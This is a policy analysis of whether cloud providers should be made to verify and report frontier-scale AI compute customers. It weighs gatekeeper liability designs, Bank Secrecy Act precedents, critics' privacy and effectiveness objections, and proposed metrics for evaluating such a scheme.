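Kraakman thought holding gatekeepers liable made sense only under four conditions. The misconduct must be serious, and direct penalties must fail to deter it. Gatekeepers must have too little reason of their own to police it. They must be able to prevent it reliably, regardless of the wrongdoer's preferences or the other gatekeepers it could turn to. And the law must be able to get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

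Direct penalties would do little to the developer behind Ferncliff, which may own nothing that an American court could seize. They work much better against OpenAI or Anthropic, which a regulator can fine. The gatekeeper theory also fits imperfectly, because it assumes the customer is doing something wrong that the provider could stop. Training a frontier model is legal in the United States, and so was renting chips to Shenzhen University. If a scheme does no more than list large customers, the provider's offense is failing to ask or to report. A fine for that is easier to justify than making the provider pay for whatever the customer's model does later.

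In nearly every case, providers have little incentive of their own to check whether a customer might harm others. They check whether the customer can pay, and Ferncliff could pay. Spier and Van Loo (2025), who study the liability of online platforms, distinguish a platform's incentives to protect bystanders from its incentives to protect its users. A cloud company that treats its customers badly loses business, but the victims of a customer's model can't take their business elsewhere because they aren't the company's customers.

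Whether a provider can prevent the misconduct depends on the threshold for checks. Few companies can supply 20,000 chips on one fast network, so a customer refused by one has few alternatives. But a university that wants 16 chips can go to a small reseller or buy its own. Even at frontier scale, a refusal works only while providers in other countries ask similar questions and China's own chips remain scarce.

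The cost of detection also depends on the threshold. The $250,000 check assumed earlier is a tiny expense relative to Ferncliff's order, but it would make no sense for a $5,000 fine-tuning job. Some facts are hard to find however much a provider spends, including who controls a well-hidden fund and what the chips are actually computing. A provider can fairly be held liable for failing to notice that the fund's controller was unknown, but it would hardly be fair to hold it liable for failing to identify that controller.

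| Condition | Frontier-scale customers | Small accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct penalties don't deter serious misconduct | Holds for hidden foreign customers; doubtful for well-known domestic developers | Holds for attackers whom nobody can trace |
| Private incentives are weak | Holds | Holds |
| The provider can prevent the misconduct | Holds while customers have few alternatives | Mostly fails |
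| Detection is affordable | Holds for identity; doubtful for hidden owners and purpose | Holds only for a basic identity check |

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) warns that such conditions are hard to establish, especially when a new liability is added to existing ones. It also notes that gatekeepers working on the same transaction may suspect nothing until they pool what they know. Tuch, in *Multiple Gatekeepers*, identifies gaps of this kind in US securities law, where several firms divide the work. Compute has the same problem when one company leases out the chips and another runs the building, since each can assume that the other checked the customer. The company that is not legally responsible for the customer's file should have to share what it knows with the one that is.

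### What happened after the Bank of Boston case

The early history of the Bank Secrecy Act shows that a duty without credible penalties can achieve little. Congress passed the act, the basis of the $10,000 cash-reporting rule, in 1970. Ten years later, GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could not tell how well banks were complying. Bank examiners had found violations at fewer than 2 percent of institutions, but studies by the Treasury and the Customs Service suggested that many transactions went unreported.

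In February 1985, the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to a felony for not reporting $1.2 billion in cash transactions with nine foreign banks. It paid a $500,000 fine, a record at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Capitol Hill Probers Still Zero in on Bank of Boston*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bank of Boston reassures shareholders* describes how auditors at other banks then reviewed their books, and within weeks several major banks admitted failures of their own. The Internal Revenue Service received 68,218 cash transaction reports in January 1985 and more than 270,000 a month a year later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers* (1986).

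The fine was only 0.04 percent of the unreported money, so its size can't explain much of this. *U.S. Banks Learned About Money Laundering the Hard Way* (Fenner, 1995) quotes a lawyer for the American Bankers Association, who said the industry had been "dragged kicking and screaming to compliance" and that the bad publicity had been a wake-up call. Larger penalties soon followed, so the effect of the first is hard to isolate. Crocker National Bank paid $2.25 million that August, and Bank of America paid $4.75 million in January 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B of A Fined $4.75 Million for Not Reporting Cash Dealings*. Still, a fourfold rise within about a year, after so long under the same law, is strong evidence that prosecution changed what banks did.

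The government was less ready than the banks. GAO's *Federal Regulatory Agencies' Efforts To Ensure Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1985) found that regulators gave compliance examinations low priority and tended to assign less experienced staff to them. The Internal Revenue Service then fell badly behind in processing the new reports, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (1986). GAO's *Money Laundering* (1992) found that the Treasury left some penalty cases idle until the deadline for bringing them had passed.

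A duty to report cash transactions above a fixed sum is unusually easy to enforce, because an investigator can count the transactions and compare them with the reports. A duty to report every customer above a compute threshold would be similar, since an auditor could compare the reports with the bills. A duty to report suspicious customers depends on judgment, and banks may have become too cautious in exercising it. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acceleration in Suspicious Activity Reporting Warrants Another Look* counted 927,000 suspicious activity reports by banks in 2014, 55 percent more than the pre-2001 trend would have produced. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 had not directly widened the range of activities that banks had to report. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, but a bank that fears a penalty also has a strong reason to report customers it doesn't suspect.

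### How strict the duty should be

Economists often favor strict liability, under which a company pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. The company then has a reason to work out for itself how much care is worthwhile. *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (Hamdani, 2002) shows why strict liability works poorly when applied to a third party.

In the example, a website has photographs worth $200 each to its owner. One in ten infringes someone's copyright and causes $1,000 of harm. (Hamdani gives the amounts without a currency.) Filter A catches half of the infringing photographs. Filter B catches 60 percent of them but also removes a tenth of the legal ones. Both cost $20 per photograph. An owner who ran the site on her own computer would choose A, which leaves her $120 per photograph, against $110 with B. A hosting company on a fixed fee would choose B, because its costs per photograph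 are $60 with B and $70 with A, and it loses nothing when the filter removes legal photographs.

A cloud company bills by the chip-hour, so it loses money when it refuses a customer, but it ignores what the customer loses. In an example with invented figures, a provider receives 100 large orders a year, 95 from honest customers and five from customers hiding a prohibited owner. Each order would earn the provider $10 million in profit. An honest order is worth a further $20 million to the customer, and serving a customer with a hidden owner does $200 million of net harm. The table compares three policies.

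| Policy | Spending on checks | Honest customers refused | Hidden customers served | Provider's cost before penalties | Cost to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checks | $0 | 0 | 5 | $0 | $1,000 million |
| Standard check | $25 million | 1 | 2 | $65 million | $455 million |
| Deeper check, and refusal in any doubt | $50 million | 15 | 1 | $240 million | $700 million |

The provider's cost includes the profit it loses on every order it refuses. The standard check is best for society, but the liability rule determines which policy is cheapest for the provider.

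| Rule | Cheapest policy for the provider | Spending on checks | Customers refused, honest and hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No liability | No checks | $0 | 0 |
| Strict liability for the full $200 million | Refusal in any doubt | $50 million | 19 |
| Strict liability with a $100 million penalty | Standard check | $25 million | 4 |
| Negligence, with a clear standard | Standard check | $25 million | 4 |
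| Liability only for what the provider knows | No checks | $0 | 0 |
| Safe harbor for following a set procedure | Standard check | $25 million | 4 |

Under full strict liability, refusing every doubtful customer costs the provider $440 million, against $465 million for the standard check. Any penalty between about $22 million and $175 million per hidden customer would make the standard check cheaper. But Hamdani points out that reduced penalties work properly only if the gatekeeper loses something by refusing a customer. When chips are scarce, a provider can rent a refused customer's chips to the next company in the queue. If it loses no profit by refusing, the workable range shrinks to between $8 million and $25 million, and the $100 million penalty leads it to refuse 15 honest customers. A regulator would have to keep adjusting the penalty as the rental market changed.

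Partnoy (2001), in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers*, suggested a different limit on gatekeepers' liability for securities fraud. Gatekeepers would be strictly liable but could agree to pay only a disclosed percentage of the damages. This is harder to apply to compute, because there may be no damages award to take a percentage of.

Under a **negligence** rule, the provider pays only if a court finds that it took too little care. If everyone knows what the standard is, the provider will run the standard check. If it saw more than a 44 percent chance that a court would reject that check, refusing all doubtful customers would be cheaper. If other customers were waiting to replace them, that threshold would fall to 6 percent. Courts normally make a standard clearer by deciding many cases, but a scheme with a few dozen top-tier customers might produce hardly any.

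Under a knowledge standard, a provider is liable only for what it knows, so one that never asked about the Cayman fund is safer than one that did. Hamdani cites a report that eBay deliberately avoided screening auctions in advance because what it learned could have made it liable under a 1998 copyright law. The November 2026 export rule also depends on "knowledge", but it reduces this problem by counting deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

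Under a **safe harbor**, a provider that completes a published procedure escapes liability. It knows in advance how much checking is enough, but has no reason to do more. If the procedure lets it write "controller unknown" and proceed, it can do that with Ferncliff and hand over the chips. An agency has to keep the procedure up to date, although it can probably do so faster than courts could.

Hamdani favors combining fixed monitoring rules with liability for what a company actually knows, and this combination suits compute providers well. The rules should state what a provider must do when it can't answer a question about a customer. For a top-tier customer, the provider should have to send the question to the government and wait for a response. Following the rules should protect a provider from liability unless it knows its customer is lying.

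The penalty should apply to the missed check, whether or not harm follows. Hamdani compares this to alcohol sales, where a seller who doesn't ask for identification can pay a penalty even if the customer turns out to be an adult. Harm from a frontier model might appear years later and be impossible to trace to one rental.

The necessary penalty depends on the chance of detection. If the cloud company's margin on Ferncliff's order was 20 percent, it would earn about $52 million by not asking a question that would end the deal. If auditors read one file in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $520 million to outweigh that profit. More frequent audits would let a regulator use much smaller fines, which are also easier to impose on a two-year-old cloud company with few assets.

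### Providers with a stake in their customers

*Reluctant Guardians* (2015) observes that accountants, lawyers and bankers exist mainly to sell services, and that detecting misconduct is secondary. The same is true of cloud companies, and some also own stakes in their customers, as Anthropic's three big cloud suppliers do in Anthropic.

A provider that owns shares in a customer knows that customer well, but it may not report a problem, such as a training run the customer should have declared, because a regulator's intervention would lower the shares' value. Suppose each refusal in the earlier example therefore cost the provider $50 million instead of $10 million. Under strict liability, the provider would prefer the standard check to no check only if the penalty exceeded $75 million, compared with $22 million for a provider without shares.

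Large sales can create the same conflict without any shareholding. A company that depends on one customer as heavily as CoreWeave does could endanger its own survival by cutting that customer off. A provider's concern for its reputation may also not be enough to keep it careful. *Intermediaries Revisited* notes that in theory, certifiers that depend on repeat business should be almost infallible, yet credit rating agencies made serious misjudgments in the 2008 financial crisis.

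A provider may also compete with its customer, as Google and SpaceX do with Anthropic. Such a provider could use an unfinished ownership check as an excuse to delay a rival, and higher penalties for missed checks would give it a better excuse. *The New Gatekeepers* warns that badly designed rules for firms that police others can give those firms broad authority without accountability.

Limiting the provider's discretion is therefore better than adjusting its penalty. If a provider must report every customer above the threshold, it has less room to stay silent about one it has invested in. When a provider owns shares in a customer or competes with it, an auditor assigned by the regulator should check the usage records, and the regulator should decide any disputed refusal. The provider should have to disclose even a small shareholding, because it can be worth more than the rental contract.

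### Customers that providers may drop

The main objection to liability is that providers will protect themselves by dropping small or foreign customers. Something similar happened in 2000, when the band Metallica sued Yale University because its students were using Napster, a music-sharing service. Yale immediately blocked Napster. Hamdani cites a survey from that year which found that 34 percent of 50 universities had blocked it. Universities lost little by blocking it, since few students choose a university for its internet service. Once the press took an interest, universities began refusing the music industry's requests to block Napster.

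Liability can also drive customers away by raising prices. Hamdani (2003) argues in *Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers will charge more to cover their risk, and that this may drive out only law-abiding clients. An honest start-up facing a higher price can rent abroad, but a company that can't legally buy the chips may be willing to pay more.

Supporters can reply that, with a high threshold, providers would not face penalties over most of their customers. A student's account might earn a provider $200 a year, so having to spend $300 on a check would be reason enough to close it. A customer at the second-tier limit pays about $20 million a year, and even a $250,000 check would cost only about 1.25 percent of that. Heim and colleagues similarly expect their measures to have a limited effect on competition, because the measures would cover only customers whose workloads cost tens of millions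 of dollars or more.

This answers the objection for small customers, provided that the basic identity check on their accounts carries only light penalties. It answers the objection less well for foreign companies above the threshold. An Indian laboratory with one Chinese investor may be lawful, but a provider with American customers waiting can avoid trouble by refusing it. A safe harbor helps only if the laboratory can complete the procedure, which therefore has to accept foreign documents and specify how much investment from a listed country matters. When a registry doesn't show who owns a company, the provider should be able to ask the government and get an answer by a fixed date.

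The law should also make providers answerable for refusing customers. Hamdani notes that two American internet laws effectively protect companies from claims by users whose material they remove on suspicion, which gives the companies even less reason to be accurate. Hamdani would require hosts to tell users at once when they remove something, so that users can reply with facts the host lacks. The law could likewise require a compute provider that refuses a large customer to say which question remains unanswered and allow time for a reply. The provider could withhold a reason that would reveal a government investigation, but the regulator should then review the refusal.

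## Judging the objections that verification is surveillance or does not work

In April 2024, companies and civil-liberties groups sent the Commerce Department their objections to a proposal that would make cloud companies identify customers. These filings are still the most detailed case against verification. The proposal was aimed at hackers and covered foreign accounts of any size, so each objection needs to be reassessed for a scheme that starts at frontier-scale compute.

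Some of the critics also had money at stake. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) represents cloud, hosting and data center companies, most of them small or medium-sized. CCIA (2024) is another trade association, and its members include large cloud companies.

### Identity data on lawful customers

The coalition's central complaint is that a rule about foreigners makes providers identify everybody. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024) points out that a driver's license wouldn't prove that someone was a "US person", since foreign visitors can get one. Individual customers would instead have to show a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate. Providers would probably keep copies to show auditors, which would give hackers a reason to steal them.

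CDT was especially worried about journalists, dissidents and business people who travel abroad. The Global Network Initiative (GNI, 2024) expected governments to demand the stored data as well.

The dispute over cost shows how much the total depends on the rule's scope. Commerce's low estimate assumed 25 providers, each with 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year, at $39 per check. The coalition pointed to a census category with more than 17,000 companies and to a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 per review. With 1,000 accounts per provider, Commerce's figures give slightly under $1 million a year, while the coalition's highest figures give $76.5 billion. Neither total is a forecast, since few bloggers would need the kind of review a bank does. But even at $4,500 each, reviewing only the roughly 40 customers estimated earlier to hold more than 16,000 H100s would cost $180,000.

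Supporters reply that the data already exist. Issues in Science and Technology argues that verification would formalize what providers already do in some cases, and that the government would see customers' identities but not their content. Providers do already know who pays, which chips customers use and for how many hours. But according to the coalition, they rarely, if ever, ask about beneficial owners, so most of the ownership data would be new. The full file proposed earlier also includes owners' birth dates, home addresses and ID numbers. If 40 companies listed 15 people each, providers would hold these details for about 600 people, most of them connected to companies that spend at least $35 million a month on chips.

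The design determines whether the supporters' claim holds:

| Design choice | Adds little new data | Adds a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must prove their identity | Companies above a frontier threshold | Everyone, to find out who is foreign |
| What a small customer provides | A name and a traceable payment | A passport and a home address |
| What happens to identity documents | The provider records the result and deletes the copy | The provider keeps copies for years |
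| What the government receives | Names and chip-hours above the threshold | Full files, or access to all customer lists |

The lowest of the three tiers proposed earlier, a basic check on every account renting AI chips, is the hardest to defend. If it required passports, the critics would be largely right. CDT's remedies suit this tier well: specifying what evidence is acceptable, destroying documents promptly after checking them, and keeping less data for less time. Investigators would have a weaker trail, since a stolen card might pass, but that is an acceptable tradeoff for not collecting students' passports.

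The coalition's proposed remedies would be too weak for large orders. It wanted to exempt mass-market services. For other services, a provider could have treated a customer as American based on a US billing address. For a foreign company, the provider would have needed to make only two good-faith requests for ownership details at sign-up, which could be by email, and another each year. Ferncliff, the invented robot maker under secret Chinese control, could have passed as American by giving its Delaware address.

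Some companies objected to the breadth of the proposal rather than to all verification. Microsoft itself had proposed customer checks in 2023. A year later, it asked Commerce to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and concentrate on the most useful data (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). BSA, a software industry group, wanted the rule to exclude ready-made software and development platforms. A compute threshold would meet much of both requests.

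### Trade secrets and legal limits on reporting

ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argues that foreign customers don't want Washington to know how and why they use the cloud, and that reports on AI training could expose trade secrets. Such exposure was a serious risk under the 2024 proposal, because the reports would have included details of the training run and the customer's cybersecurity practices.

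A report limited to names, chips and dates reveals much less, but a rival who saw it could still infer that a new model was coming. A prospectus and satellite images already reveal much of this about Anthropic. A start-up that hasn't announced its project has more to lose. The law should therefore keep model designs out of the reports, exempt the reports from public-records requests and penalize officials who leak them.

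ITIF also challenges the comparison with banks. A bank sees the content of a transaction, so it has some basis for calling it suspicious, whereas a cloud company generally can't see what its customer is doing. This is a good argument against making compute providers report suspicions, but a weaker one against making them report every customer above a threshold, which only requires measuring how much compute each customer uses. Bank reporting produces millions of suspicious activity reports a year, which makes it hard to accept the claim in Issues in Science and Technology that it doesn't amount to surveillance of customers' finances. The better defense of a compute scheme is that it could collect far less than banks do.

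The legal objection, that the Stored Communications Act bars routine reports, is stronger. CDT notes that officials generally need at least a subpoena to obtain a customer's name and payment details, and perhaps a court order for records of network addresses. The emergency exception requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But CDT accepts that requiring providers only to keep records wouldn't conflict with the act. The US government could therefore start by requiring providers to keep records, which investigators would obtain through legal process, and ask Congress for authority before requiring routine reports. The Cloud Security Act wouldn't provide that authority, because it covers only voluntary reports.

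### New purposes and foreign imitators

The worry that verification will be used for new purposes is well founded, because within three years the 2021 order on hackers became the basis for a proposal to require reports on AI training. CCIA also worries that other governments could copy an American rule to identify dissidents, journalists and human-rights workers. Those governments could also demand the files that the rule would make foreign resellers keep.

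Governments don't need to wait for an American example to require customer verification. In 2022 India's cybersecurity agency ordered cloud, data center and virtual private network (VPN) companies to verify customers' names and addresses, record their ownership and their purpose in using the service, and keep the data for at least five years. Several large VPN companies responded by removing their servers from India.

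An American scheme that covered only frontier-scale customers would give other governments little excuse to track dissidents, because dissidents don't rent computing power on the scale of 16,000 H100s. The United States would itself create the danger posed by resellers' customer files, but it could reduce that danger by having the company that runs the chips keep the files on large customers and by not requiring resellers to keep identity documents for small ones.

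### Customers who leave for foreign clouds

The trade groups predicted that an American rule would send customers abroad. ITIF expected European governments to use the reports against American providers. France already uses a US law on access to data held overseas this way, and its security label for cloud companies effectively excludes American firms. SIIA and other associations warned in a joint letter (SIIA, 2024) that the rule's privacy implications would erode trust in US providers.

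Small customers might plausibly switch to foreign providers to avoid verification, because they can open an account with a European company in minutes. A customer that needs 20,000 chips on one network has fewer choices, and the largest sites with named users are in the United States. Long contracts would also keep some customers from leaving. The risk of losing a customer is greatest with a foreign laboratory that hasn't signed a contract yet and can wait a few months for capacity elsewhere.

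Nobody has measured how many customers verification drives away from compute providers, because the Commerce Department never finalized its proposal. A regulator could measure this by asking providers how many large customers abandoned an order during the checks, and whether they later rented from someone else. If many lawful customers left, the government would lose track of them and hurt its own industry. Common rules among countries that host large data centers would reduce the incentive to leave.

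### Known developers and the gaps in coverage

The objection that verification doesn't work starts from the fact that everyone already knows who OpenAI and Anthropic are. Verification is therefore useful only for finding new AI developers and checking how much compute the known companies rent.

Finding developers the government doesn't already know about might have only modest value. If providers spent $250,000 on each of 40 top-tier customers and the government spent $2 million reading the reports, the scheme would cost $12 million a year. If two of the 40 were previously unknown developers, each discovery would cost $6 million. That is cheap compared with a frontier training run, but expensive if officials could have found both companies in the business press.

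Owned clusters and foreign clouds are a bigger gap, since frontier developers rent only an estimated 40 to 60 percent of their compute, and some of their providers are beyond the reach of an American rule. These gaps would defeat a scheme meant to halt all frontier training, but they matter less for a register of large tenants, as long as officials don't treat it as a list of all frontier developers.

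### Actors who hide behind others

The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of industry executives, concluded in 2023 that the identity checks in the 2021 order "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign actors, according to the coalition. The committee recommended developing a framework of best practices before considering identity checks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called on the government to revise or rescind the order. ITIF listed ways to evade a check, including stolen payment details, shell companies and verified accounts bought from criminals. CCIA gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that worked through other people's compromised equipment and so never had to become a customer.

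Most of these ways of evading verification work badly at frontier scale. Hijacked routers can't train a frontier model, and a company whose account suddenly ran 20,000 extra chips would notice the bill. Shell companies are the exception. Ferncliff had authentic documents, a real business and a hidden owner, and a determined state could set up several companies like it.

Critics propose replacing identity checks with programs that look for abusive behavior. The 2024 proposal would have let providers with such a program apply for an exemption, and IST, a security think tank, studied whether a consortium of providers could run one. These programs make sense against hackers, whose attacks leave traces and victims, but they would do little against Ferncliff, because a secret training run looks like a paying customer's ordinary work.

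Avellar and Grunewald reply that a check can be valuable even if adversaries can evade it, as long as it raises their costs. But the added expense may be small. Suppose, as an invented example, that a check stops 60 percent of front companies, and that building a convincing front company takes six months and $5 million. A state that prepared five at once would spend $25 million, about a tenth of the price of Ferncliff's order. If each independently had a 40 percent chance of passing, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one got through.

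The chances needn't be independent, though. Suppose the five companies shared a lawyer, a lender or an investment fund, and providers reported every refusal to the same office. The first refusal could then expose the other four. The trail is therefore worth more than the added expense, but only if somebody compares records across providers and keeps refused applications as well as approved ones. If the scheme succeeded and a suspicious model appeared a year later, investigators could also search the files for customers who had enough chips and an unresolved question about their owners.

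### Needed compute falls as methods improve

As algorithms improve, it becomes harder to answer both the objection that verification is surveillance and the objection that it doesn't work. If the compute needed for a particular dangerous capability halved every year, a threshold of 16,000 H100s would have to fall to 2,000 after three years and 500 after five to keep covering that capability. On the rough estimate used earlier, the number of customers above the threshold would rise from 40 to about 300 and then 1,200, even if the rental market didn't grow.

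A government that left the threshold unchanged would gradually lose track of the capability. If it kept lowering the threshold, it would have to ask hundreds of ordinary businesses for personal data about their owners, which would make the surveillance objection much stronger. It can put off this choice by using verification only to track the largest customers at any given time. If it wants to control a fixed capability, it should plan from the start for other measures to take over, such as safeguards at model services.

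Interconnected raises the related problem that, for foreign threats, the customer's identity matters more than how much compute it uses. An order from a blacklisted company matters even if it is small. Sanctions screening can catch that company if it orders under its own name, with little loss of privacy for anyone, but it won't catch a new shell company.

### What evidence exists

The evidence consists mainly of theory, comparisons with finance and a few cases. Theory explains why a provider that can refuse 20,000 chips has leverage over a customer, but it can't be used to estimate how many hidden owners a check would find. Bank of Boston's prosecution shows that penalties can make companies file reports, although more reports don't prove that money laundering fell. Reuters' discovery that Shenzhen University had bought cloud services shows that a gap existed, but a routine check on the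 account holder might have recorded only the intermediary.

The critics have little evidence too. The advisory committee said nobody had briefed it on rigorous studies of the policies it was comparing, so its conclusion was an expert judgment. That conclusion concerned hackers' use of ordinary servers, so it supports doubts about checks on small accounts but has little bearing on frontier clusters.

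No trial or audit of customer verification at compute providers seems to be public. The US rule of January 2026 on chip sales to China requires recipients to screen remote users, but no results appear to be public. The November rule has been in force for less than three weeks. Its first real test is the license deadline for existing data centers on February 17, 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security could publish how many applied and how many of their customers it hadn't known about.

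The most relevant experiment comes from outside computing. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as clients and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for others. Nearly half of the replies didn't ask for proper identification, although international standards call for it. The experiment tested whether firms asked for identification, not whether they could detect a good forgery, so it isn't evidence about the harder problem that Ferncliff poses. But a regulator could use the same method to test compute providers.

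The 2024 *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, sensibly suggested that the agency develop customer identification first and then revise it in consultation with providers. It also called for a clearer explanation of what monitoring AI models was meant to achieve. No one can choose the right measures until the agency states that aim.

### How to evaluate a scheme

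An evaluator should choose the measures of success before the scheme starts and record what the government already knows. Otherwise, officials could later credit the scheme with finding companies the government already knew about, such as OpenAI.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What to watch for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Compute of verified large customers, divided by all compute in use at that scale, including owned clusters | A high figure that counts only providers already in the scheme |
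| False alarms | Lawful customers flagged, divided by all customers flagged; also the days each one lost | Foreign companies waiting longer than American ones with similar files |
| Cost per verified customer | Spending by providers, customers and government, divided by completed files | Low costs achieved by accepting "controller unknown" |
| Time to detect | Days from signing the contract to identifying a problem | Discoveries after the customer has received the chips |
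| Additional cases found | Confirmed cases that no other source had revealed, with a separate count of unknown but lawful developers | Cases already known from the press, intelligence or developers' own reports |

The number of reports would be a bad measure of success, since providers can raise it by reporting harmless customers. A false alarm rate should also be reported with the number of customers flagged. If the check flagged five customers and four were lawful, the rate would be 80 percent, but an analyst could resolve all five cases and the delays might be tolerable. With 500 flagged customers, the same rate would leave 400 lawful companies waiting for an answer.

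The number of additional cases that verification finds is the most important measure and the hardest to interpret. If one of 40 customers were a front, a check that caught 60 percent of fronts would miss it 40 percent of the time. Finding no additional cases in the first year could mean that the check had failed, that it had deterred everyone, or that there was nobody to find.

Test orders would help separate these explanations. The regulator could create companies with hidden owners, have them request large clusters, and cancel before the provider reserved any chips. If providers caught 18 of 30, the true detection rate for similar companies would probably be between 42 and 75 percent. The regulator should also have some lawful but unusual companies place orders, such as a foreign laboratory with a complicated ownership structure, because a provider could catch every front company by refusing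 anyone unfamiliar.

The privacy safeguards need separate tests. An independent inspector should check how many people's details providers and officials hold, how often and why officials looked at them, and whether providers deleted documents on time. The inspector should publish the results alongside the cases found. If the files grew every year while verification found no additional cases and the test orders kept getting through, lawmakers would have good reason to end the scheme.
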